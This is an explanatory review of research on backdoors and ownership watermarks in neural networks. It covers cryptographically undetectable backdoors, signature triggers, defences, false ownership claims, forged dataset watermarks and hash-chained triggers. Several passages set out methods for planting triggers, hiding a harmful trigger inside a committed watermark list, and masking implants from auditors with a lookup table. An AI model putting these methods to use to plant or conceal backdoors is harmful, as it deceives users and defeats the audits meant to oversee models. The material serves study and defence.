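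According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), these results apply only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) says that the 2022 paper left open whether white-box undetectability is possible for general models. Later researchers extended white-box undetectability to other networks and to language models by using program obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can understand its workings. But *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* describes this tool as still impractical.

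The Fourier-feature backdoor is also weaker than it looks. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that someone without the key can efficiently find deceptive inputs that work even better than the planted ones.

### Not finding a backdoor, and not knowing whose it is

A defender may be unable to detect a backdoor, or may find one and be unable to tell whose it is. The 2022 results are about detecting backdoors, and they depend on particular constructions and on limits to the tester's computing power. The total-variation limit is about identifying a backdoor's purpose, and it holds even if the tester has found the trigger and has unlimited computing power.

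If nobody can tell an owner's watermarked model and an attacker's backdoored model apart from an honestly trained one, nobody can tell the two from each other. They can also be impossible to tell apart when both are detectable, because a company can find a working trigger without learning why somebody planted it. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* describes an intermediate case, in which a language model's weights may reveal that it has a backdoor, but nobody can efficiently activate the backdoor without the secret, even with the weights.

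Bogdanov and colleagues present a construction for which both questions are practically unanswerable from the model. It applies to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed table of random numbers, A, that compresses n input values into a smaller number m. The trainer chooses a secret z, a list of n entries that are each 1 or −1, and then draws A so that Az is almost zero. For any input x,

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

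so the network gives almost the same output for x + z as for x. Someone with z can therefore produce a different input that the network treats almost identically, but cannot choose an arbitrary label for it. The proof also requires that the inputs be whole numbers within a fixed range and that the later layers neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink differences.

The total variation distance between the backdoored models and honest ones is about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If n is 10,000 times m, the distance is about 0.01, so even a tester with unlimited computing power would be right at most about 50.5% of the time when both kinds of model are equally likely. The tester could find a working z by trying every possibility, but this would not show that anybody had planted it, because an honestly drawn table will usually have one too.

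Bogdanov and colleagues present the same secret as a proof of ownership. The trainer reveals z, and a checker queries the model on z and on an input of all zeros. The checker accepts the claim if the two outputs are nearly identical, because nobody else could feasibly have found z. An owner and an attacker using this method draw z from the same distribution, so D is 0, and no test of the model can reveal the trainer's purpose.

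### One signature scheme, two uses

*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* builds both an attack and a watermark from the signature backdoor and tests them on image classifiers. In both, a signature checker runs alongside an ordinary network. If the checker receives a valid signature, its output replaces the network's.

For the attack, the sender hides a short message and its signature in the least significant bits of the picture's colour values, where the eye cannot see them. The message includes the picture's true label, and the checker makes the model return a different one. For the watermark, the owner takes 100 pictures of handwritten digits, computes a label for each from the picture itself and a secret key, and signs the pictures. An auditor submits the signed pictures and counts how many of the owner's labels the model returns.

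The table shows the results for ResNet-18. For the attack, the "no valid signature" column refers to pictures with the signature in the wrong place.

| Use and measure | Dataset | No valid signature | Valid signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack: true labels returned | CIFAR-10 | 92.29% | 0.80% |
| Attack: true labels returned | ImageNet | 80.11% | 1.03% |
| Watermark: owner's labels returned | CIFAR-10 | 14% | 100% |
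| Watermark: owner's labels returned | ImageNet | 0% | 100% |

Clean accuracy did not drop, because the network's own weights stayed the same. The same group used the construction to tell customers apart by giving each of 100 simulated copies its own labels for the same trigger pictures. Each copy matched all of its own labels. On CIFAR-10, a copy matched 10% of another copy's labels on average and 23% at most.

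The watermark seems to give the owner much the same power as the attacker, since the owner can sign any new picture and override the network's answer for it. The transfer test would then score the watermark like an attack. But a leaked signature works for only one message, so it harms users much less than a leaked company name would.

The theoretical guarantee covers the model's answers but not the time they take. The model has to look for a signature in every picture, so a user who timed its answers might become suspicious. Extracting and checking a longer signature, from a scheme designed to resist quantum computers, took up to 25.8 times as long as running ResNet-18 itself.

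*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* also claims that the watermark survives any change to the classifier. Its proof assumes that the signature checker stays in place. But a thief who obtained the whole model through malware or an insider, as the paper describes, could read the code and remove the checker. The watermark's security therefore depends on people having only black-box access.

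### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user who cares only about safety may not need to know whether a backdoor exists. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) discuss several ways to neutralise an undetected backdoor.

If the user specifies the training algorithm, the trainer can prove cryptographically that they followed it. The user must also control the random numbers used in training, because the Fourier-feature attack manipulates only those. This approach works only when the trainer supplies computing power, not expertise. A model trained with an owner's trigger set would also fail verification unless the user had agreed to the trigger set beforehand.

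Further training is less promising. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to turn any network into one that computes the same function but does not change under gradient descent, the standard training procedure. They make three copies of the network and add a final unit that takes a majority vote. Changing any single weight slightly does not affect the result, so the gradient is zero and training leaves the weights unchanged. This is weaker than the persistence that Adi and colleagues assumed for watermarks, because someone who can inspect the network can keep one copy and retrain it alone.

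The user can also smooth the model by averaging its answers over many noisy versions of each input. If the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor, the triggered input and the original get nearly the same answer. But the user has to know roughly how large that change is, and an attacker who knows the amount of noise can design a trigger that survives it.

Smoothing would probably weaken a trigger that is a faint pattern, whether an owner or an attacker planted it. If the trigger is an abstract picture, the model might still return the planted label, because smoothing's guarantee covers only small changes to ordinary images.

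Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, propose methods that do not depend on the trigger's size. They compare these methods to washing one's hands, which removes germs without the need to see them. They start from an old technique for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, where only the last two digits count, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute 3 + 4, the user picks a random number, say 58, and asks the program for 3 + 58, which is 61, and 4 − 58, which is 46. The user then asks for 61 + 46, which is 7. If errors are independent, all three answers are right about 61% of the time, so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result is very reliable.

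Their method for models works similarly when the true answers lie close to a linear function of the input. To estimate the answer for a suspicious input x, the defender queries the model at two random points on a straight line through x and extends the line through the two answers to x. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the estimates, which removes the effect of a few bad answers. The defender never relies on the model's answer at x, where a backdoor would act. The number of queries does not grow with the number of input values, but the method can considerably amplify small errors in the model.

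Goldwasser and colleagues also cover polynomials and a class of functions that includes small decision trees. Their proofs assume that the defender knows which kind of function the task follows and that the inputs follow a known distribution. Image recognition and language are not known to meet these conditions, and they call the results preliminary evidence that similar methods might work for real models.

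No efficient method can cover every task if certain cryptographic assumptions hold. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) cites the proof, by Christiano and co-authors, that no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which includes almost any function a computer can calculate in reasonable time.

### Would it erase a watermark?

The 2024 methods aim to make a model answer essentially as a clean model would, regardless of how the supplier chose the original model. The proofs apply to both malicious and harmless choices, so the methods should also remove an owner's planted answers. If the owner gave an ordinary picture a wrong label, the cleaned model would usually return the right label. For an abstract picture, the cleaned model's answer would no longer depend on the owner's label and would match it only by chance.

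Some of the methods produce a new model, which would not contain the watermark. Others correct one answer at a time and leave the original weights unchanged. An owner querying a service that used the second kind would not see the watermark, but could still find it with access to the original model.

A general cleaning method conflicts with the persistence assumption behind Adi and colleagues' proof, which is that no one can remove a watermark faster than they could train a new model. Such a method is useful only if it is faster than training from scratch. On any task where it works, a thief could use it too, so a watermark could not be persistent in their sense.

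Głuch and colleagues prove that every learnable classification task has at least one of three things: a watermark, a defence that detects or withstands deceptive inputs, or an attack that fools every model trained within a given computing budget. In their version of a watermark, the owner sends a suspect questions that look like ordinary inputs. A suspect who trained a model independently, with enough computing power, answers most of them correctly, while one who relies on the stolen model makes too many mistakes. They model the owner and the person trying to remove the watermark as opponents in a game, and show that a sufficiently good removal strategy can be turned into a defence.

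The theorem allows a task to have both a watermark and a defence, and Głuch and colleagues construct examples. Both can exist because the watermark only has to withstand people with very little computing power, while the defender may use much more. In the main theorem, an owner with a computing budget of S gets protection only against removers with a budget somewhat below √S. If this rule carried over directly to a model that took 10²⁴ operations to train, the watermark would be protected only against removers using fewer than 10¹² operations, which a modern graphics processor can perform in about a second or less. The theorem also requires triggers that nobody can distinguish from ordinary inputs, so it does not cover watermarks that use abstract pictures as triggers.

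## Can an owner prove that a hidden trigger is a watermark?

No test of a model can show why somebody planted a trigger in it, so an owner who wants to explain a trigger needs evidence about the model's history. The best candidate is the commitment that Adi and colleagues require for ownership claims, provided the owner published it before releasing the model. The commitment can help establish who knew about the trigger and when, but not whether the trigger is harmless.

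### From a found trigger to an opened commitment

Suppose a company downloads an image classifier and finds that it confidently labels one abstract picture "automobile". The publisher replies that the picture is part of its watermark. Neither side trusts the other, so they bring in an auditor.

The auditor first needs to check that the file is the one the publisher released, because the company could have trained the odd response into its own copy to accuse the publisher. The verification key of Adi and colleagues contains commitments only to the triggers and their labels. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a fuller commitment that also covers the owner's identity and the model. The auditor can check the file against a commitment of this kind.

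To claim ownership of a model, an owner only needs to have published the key before the check, but to prove that a trigger is a watermark, the owner must have published it before the model's release. Otherwise, a publisher who discovered somebody else's implant a month after release could commit to it then and present it as its own mark.

The publisher then hands over the triggers, labels and random strings. Ideally, it does this without knowing which picture the company found, so that it cannot open only a list that suits its claim. For 100 triggers, the auditor checks 200 commitments, runs the triggers through the released model and counts the matches. Finally, the auditor checks whether the picture the company found is in the list.

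This last step is easy for an abstract picture, because the auditor can check whether the two files are identical. It is harder if the company has only a pattern that a scanner reconstructed, since such patterns can look different from the planted trigger. The auditor could retrain a copy of the model until the registered pattern no longer affects it, then try the company's pattern on that copy. If the company's pattern still works, it probably activates something else. If it stops working, the two patterns may well activate the same backdoor, although retraining can also erase an unrelated one.

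### What the auditor can conclude

If the picture is on the list and every check passes, whoever made the commitment knew the picture and its label before release. An outsider who poisoned the training data normally could not have added the trigger to the publisher's commitment, but an employee might have.

| Found trigger | What the evidence supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| On the list, affects only one input | The publisher knew of it before release | Whether the model has other triggers |
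| On the list, works on new inputs | The publisher knew of it, and anyone who learns it can misuse it | Why the publisher chose it |
| Not on the list, also works on independently trained models | Probably a natural weakness or an effect of shared data | Whether anybody planted it |
| Not on the list, works only on this model | Possibly a planted trigger | Who planted it, if anyone |

A commitment to 100 triggers gives no information about any other input. A publisher could also make several commitments for one model and reveal only the list that suits it. A public register that allowed one commitment per release would make that harder, but it could not stop a publisher from planting a trigger and leaving it off the list.

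### A supplier who registers an implant

A malicious supplier could train a road-sign classifier to label any sign with a yellow sticker "speed limit". Before release, it could publish a commitment to a hundred pictures of stop signs with the sticker and call them its watermark. If a customer later discovered what the sticker does, the supplier could open the commitment.

The sticker passes every check. Verify requires the labels to be wrong, and "speed limit" is wrong for a stop sign. The commitments open correctly, and the model returns the registered labels. Verify accepts the claim because Verify is designed to establish whose model it is, and the supplier did make the model.

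Registration would also prevent the supplier from blaming an unknown outsider for the sticker after an accident, because the commitment would show that the supplier knew before release how to make the model misread stop signs. A malicious supplier therefore gains from registering only if customers or courts accept "it is our watermark" as an excuse.

Registration would lose its value as evidence if malicious suppliers came to register their triggers as often as honest owners do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of honest owners and 30% of malicious suppliers register their triggers. Finding a registered trigger then cuts the odds that the supplier is malicious to a third of what they were. If both groups registered at the same rate, the finding would leave those odds unchanged.

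The auditor can judge the sticker without knowing the motive, because the transfer test would show that it changes the labels of new signs. The operators of a register could require this test before release and reject triggers that fail it. Owners who use a company's name as a pattern would need a different design, but they could still mark their models with isolated triggers.

Such a rule would not catch a narrower implant. A supplier of a face-recognition model could register a hundred mislabelled photographs, including one of an accomplice labelled as an employee with access to a building. Each photograph would score close to zero on the transfer test. To prevent this attack, the register would also have to limit how suppliers choose their photographs and labels.

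### What disclosure costs

An honest owner may hesitate to open a commitment, because anyone who learns the triggers can train them away or block them. A thief could pose as a worried customer to get the owner to reveal the triggers.

The owner does not always have to reveal the whole secret. Adi and colleagues seal each trigger separately, so an owner can open the entry for the picture the customer found and leave the other 99 closed. By the earlier calculation, 44 triggers can be enough for a strong ownership claim, so an owner with 100 could answer up to 56 such complaints and still keep 44 secret. An owner with a pattern trigger can't do this, because a single marked picture can give away the whole secret.

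If the auditor needs to see a complete set, the owner can use a spare trigger set or the zero-knowledge protocol, which reveals only a random part of the list and proves the rest.

In the public form of this protocol, the owner hashes the commitments to produce the coin tosses that decide which entries to open. Anyone can repeat the calculation, so no checker has to be present. The owner trains only the unopened entries into the model, so the opened ones are of no use to a thief.

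Some unopened entries may carry correct labels, and any accurate model would match those. For example, if 200 entries in a list of 400 remain unopened, the proof might allow the model to miss 10 of the unopened entries (5%). If only 100 of those 200 are real triggers, all 10 misses could fall on them, so the true tolerance is 10%. Adi and colleagues accept this doubling and note that a longer list reduces it.

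A single harmful entry is enough to defeat a safety check, although an ownership claim can tolerate a few bad ones. If a malicious supplier puts one harmful trigger among the 400, the coin toss exposes it with probability one half. The supplier can also redo the commitments with new random strings, which changes the hash and therefore the tosses, until the harmful entry stays closed. This takes two attempts on average. The customer would then not see the harmful trigger, because unopened entries are kept secret to protect owners from thieves.

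### A false claim with a genuine date

Liu and colleagues show that a dishonest claimant can produce a long list of matches for a model it has never seen, even when every claim needs a dated commitment. The auditor therefore can't assume, as it has so far, that such a list must come from training.

Their attack uses adversarial examples, which are ordinary inputs with small changes that make a model give a wrong answer. For a picture x and a wrong label y′, the claimant looks for the change r that minimises

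L(F(x + r), y′) + α‖r‖

where F is the claimant's own model. The loss L is low when F gives the label y′, and the second term keeps the change small. Adversarial examples often transfer, which means that a change computed for one model also fools others trained for the same task.

The claimant trains a model on data similar to what the victim will later use, computes a list of these altered pictures and publishes a commitment to it. The victim later trains a model independently. The claimant then opens the commitment, and the victim's model makes many of the listed mistakes. Because the commitment is older than the victim's model, its date supports the false claim.

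This attack exposes a gap in the proof by Adi and colleagues that nobody can prepare a list in advance for an unknown model. An accurate model makes few mistakes on randomly drawn inputs, and Adi and colleagues assume that it also makes few on ordinary inputs selected by the claimant. Adversarial examples violate this assumption because they are selected to make accurate models fail. Adi and colleagues had themselves objected to an earlier watermark that depends on such examples, because it is unclear when they transfer from one model to another.

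The attack is easier because a judge who sees only the finished list of labels cannot check that the owner drew them at random, as the scheme requires. A claimant can alter a picture until the model gives any wrong answer, then register that answer as the label. If the scheme puts every trigger under one label or computes the label from a key, the claimant must make the model give a particular wrong answer, and alterations that do this transfer less reliably to other models.

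Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 schemes, 11 that train a watermark into the model and 5 that rely on traits the model already has, and found that all check ownership in much the same way. They tested the attack on several well-known schemes, using models trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and the model behind Amazon's Rekognition service. They report that, in realistic configurations, false claims succeeded against every scheme and model they tested.

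Whether a claim succeeds depends on how many matches the judge demands, and Liu and colleagues consider three ways to set this threshold. Suppose that independent models match 10 of 100 triggers on average and 15 at most, while surrogates trained on the outputs of the owner's model match 70 on average and 60 at least. The judge could use the highest result for an independent model (15), the lowest for a surrogate (60), or the average over equal numbers of both (40). A false claim with 50 matches would pass the thresholds of 15 and 40 but fail the threshold of 60. However, a thief could escape the threshold of 60 by weakening the watermark slightly, and Liu and colleagues think the average is the most sensible choice in practice.

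Watermarks that consist of correct answers are even easier to claim falsely. Under the scheme of Le Merrer and colleagues, a false claimant can submit ordinary pictures with their true labels, and any good model will give the same labels.

*FIT-Print* (2025) reports the same weakness in ownership tests that compare two models' behaviour without adding a watermark during training. After the attack it describes, independent models looked about as similar to the claimant's model as real copies did, or more similar, under all three methods tested.

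An auditor can guard against these claims by running the opened list through several models that neither party trained. Adversarial examples that transfer to the accused model should also fool many of the others, whereas those models should give the listed labels to an owner's abstract pictures only by chance. This test requires comparable models for the same task, which may not exist for an unusual product. It also matters for safety, because a match on transferable examples would not show that anybody had planted a backdoor.

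### Forging a dataset watermark

A person accused of theft can also produce a false mark. *Unveiling the Achilles' Heel* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical lawsuit over a dataset that its publisher has watermarked with a pattern trigger. The publisher shows the court that the defendant's model responds to the pattern. The defendant then presents a different pattern that produces the same response.

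To forge a trigger, the defendant first has to find the original. A detector that looks for unusual high-frequency detail in pictures recognised 90.2% of watermarked CIFAR-10 pictures for the BadNets trigger and at least 99.1% for five other trigger types. The defendant then trains FW-Gen, a small network that turns random noise into a forged pattern, to match the original's effect on two models. Both patterns should produce the target label on the watermarked model, and neither should change a clean model's answer.

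The court's test checks whether adding the pattern raises the probability of the target label by more than 0.2. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if the rise were no more than 0.2. The table gives some results for ResNet-18, where the pattern is a patch in the corner or a black line across the top of the image. The ImageNet models used 200 classes.

| Dataset and trigger | Original works | Forgery works | Original p-value | Forgery p-value |
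|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 100% | 100% | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁷³ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁷³ |
| CIFAR-10, line | 99.8% | 99.9% | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁰⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰¹ |
| ImageNet, faint patch | 90.9% | 95.3% | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶⁵ |
| ImageNet, faint line | 81.0% | 86.9% | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2.4 × 10⁻²⁵ |

Both patterns had a p-value of 1 on clean models. They also had a p-value of 1 with the faint line on ImageNet when the ResNet-18 model returned only labels, so neither side would have had any evidence in that case.

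Li, Liu and colleagues conclude that the court would dismiss the case because the two sides present equally strong evidence for different watermarks. That seems too generous to the defendant, because the forged pattern works only on the watermarked model. It therefore confirms that the model contains a backdoor, and it doesn't give an innocent reason why the model responds to the publisher's pattern. The court process they describe also includes no dated commitment to a pattern. If the publisher had made one before releasing the dataset, the court could see which pattern came first.

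The forgery still shows that a working pattern found by a customer may be a substitute for the registered one. For the same reason, a supplier cannot prove that it planted a pattern just by showing that the pattern works.

### Triggers made by a hash function

Both kinds of false claim depend on the freedom to adjust a trigger until the model gives the desired answer. Choi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ChainMarks*, remove this freedom by computing the triggers from a secret key K. With a hash function F and L triggers, the owner calculates

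B_L = F(K), and then B_(i−1) = F(B_i) for i = L, …, 2

Each trigger is an image that looks like random noise. To label the triggers, the owner converts their digital signature to a number with one digit for each trigger. For a classifier with ten labels, the number is decimal, and a digit of 3 assigns label 3 to the corresponding trigger.

To check a claim, a trusted party receives K, rebuilds the triggers and counts the matching labels. A forger can alter noise pictures until a model gives the right labels, but the altered pictures no longer form a chain. Starting from a new key gives the forger a valid chain, but the forger cannot control which labels the model gives. The usual methods for computing adversarial examples follow the model's gradients, which show how to change an input to change the output, and a hash function provides no useful gradient.

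In tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, an attack that forged triggers for a given model succeeded against Adi and colleagues' design and the IBM group's three, but failed against ChainMarks. Watermarking lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.3% to 91.5%. Retraining by transfer learning defeated all five designs.

The chain also lets the owner disclose only some of the triggers. Anyone who receives B₂₀ can calculate B₁₉ down to B₁, but not B₂₁. The owner can therefore use 20 triggers in one dispute and keep the rest for later. Choi and colleagues suggest accepting a CIFAR-10 claim if at least 14 of the 20 match. The probability of this happening by guessing is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

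Their rule for a full set of 100 is much weaker. They consider 14 matches sufficient and put the chance of a false match at about 2 × 10⁻¹², which effectively assumes that every label appears about ten times in the signature. But their CIFAR-10 network gave the same label to 99.6% of random inputs, so the number of accidental matches is roughly the number of times that label appears in the signature. About one random signature in eight contains it 14 times or more. To keep the chance of a false match below one in ten million for a random signature, the judge would need to require 29 matches. Most genuine marks would still be detectable, since on average 67% of the triggers survived the attacks on CIFAR-10.

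The signature must also be a real cryptographic signature. Choi and colleagues give the hash of the owner's name as an example, but anybody can calculate that, and a false claimant could try different spellings until the common label appeared often enough. The owner still needs dates as well, because a thief can choose a new key and train a second valid chain into a stolen copy.

Liu and colleagues describe claims against unseen models, which Choi and colleagues did not test. A chain should make those claims harder too, since altering a picture breaks the chain, but only if the judge refuses claims based on other schemes. The protection also depends on how the labels are computed. DAWN, one of the schemes Liu and colleagues examined, also computes labels with a secret key, but it deliberately gives nearly identical pictures the same code. More than 88% of the adversarial examples kept their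 code, and the claimant could discard the others.

A register that accepted only chained triggers would also reject the sticker and the accomplice's photograph, since a hash function could produce neither. The registered triggers would be noise pictures with labels that the supplier could hardly choose. Such triggers would do almost no harm in a road-sign classifier, but in a face-recognition service that accepts uploaded pictures, each could still give access to some employee's account. A thief's filter also detects noise more easily than any other kind of trigger, so owners would have clearer evidence but a mark that is easier to block.

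### When the claimant and the operator work together

Unlike an auditor with the weights, one who can only query an online service does not know that the answers come from the model. Li, Wang and Zhu point out that the operator can add or cancel a backdoor response with separate software, without changing the network. They therefore argue that a claim to have planted a backdoor in somebody else's service is plausible only if both parties first prove that they are not conspiring.

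Suppose an operator runs a model stolen from its real owner, and a friend of the operator holds an old commitment to 100 pictures with wrong labels. The operator puts a lookup table in front of the model that returns those labels for those pictures. The friend then "proves" ownership with 100 matches and grants the operator a licence. The commitment is genuine and may be older than the real owner's. Testing the pictures on independent models would not expose the trick, because only this service returns the committed labels.

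The same software can hide an implant. If an operator learns that a customer has found a trigger, they can make the service return the correct answer for it, so an auditor who queries the service later will see nothing wrong.

Proving that two companies have no common interest is difficult, and neither a hash chain nor a zero-knowledge proof about the triggers can do it. The auditor can avoid much of the problem by obtaining the weights and running them on a separate computer. If the planted answers appear only in the online service, they come from something other than those weights. The auditor would still need to confirm that the operator had handed over the model it uses, for example by comparing the answers from the weights and the service on many ordinary inputs.

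Li, Wang and Zhu reject a trigger as legal evidence if it does not identify the owner, because an adversary can easily create a similar one even without collusion. Liu and colleagues constructed false ownership claims that show a dated commitment does not fully answer this objection.

### Official guidance

Official texts on attacks are little help to an owner in such a dispute. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning sorts them partly by the attacker's goals and knowledge, but a defender who has found a trigger usually knows neither.

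Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs. Where appropriate, makers of these systems must also take measures against data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components. The article makes no exception for ownership marks and does not require makers to disclose triggers they planted themselves. The Act's duty to mark AI-generated content applies to a model's outputs, not to ownership marks inside the model.

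A supplier could argue that its own trigger set is not a third-party attack. That argument is reasonable for a set of a hundred abstract pictures, but weaker for a pattern trigger, because an unauthorised person who learns the pattern can use it to alter the system's outputs. A dataset watermark is harder to classify, because the dataset's publisher is a third party to the company that trains on the data.
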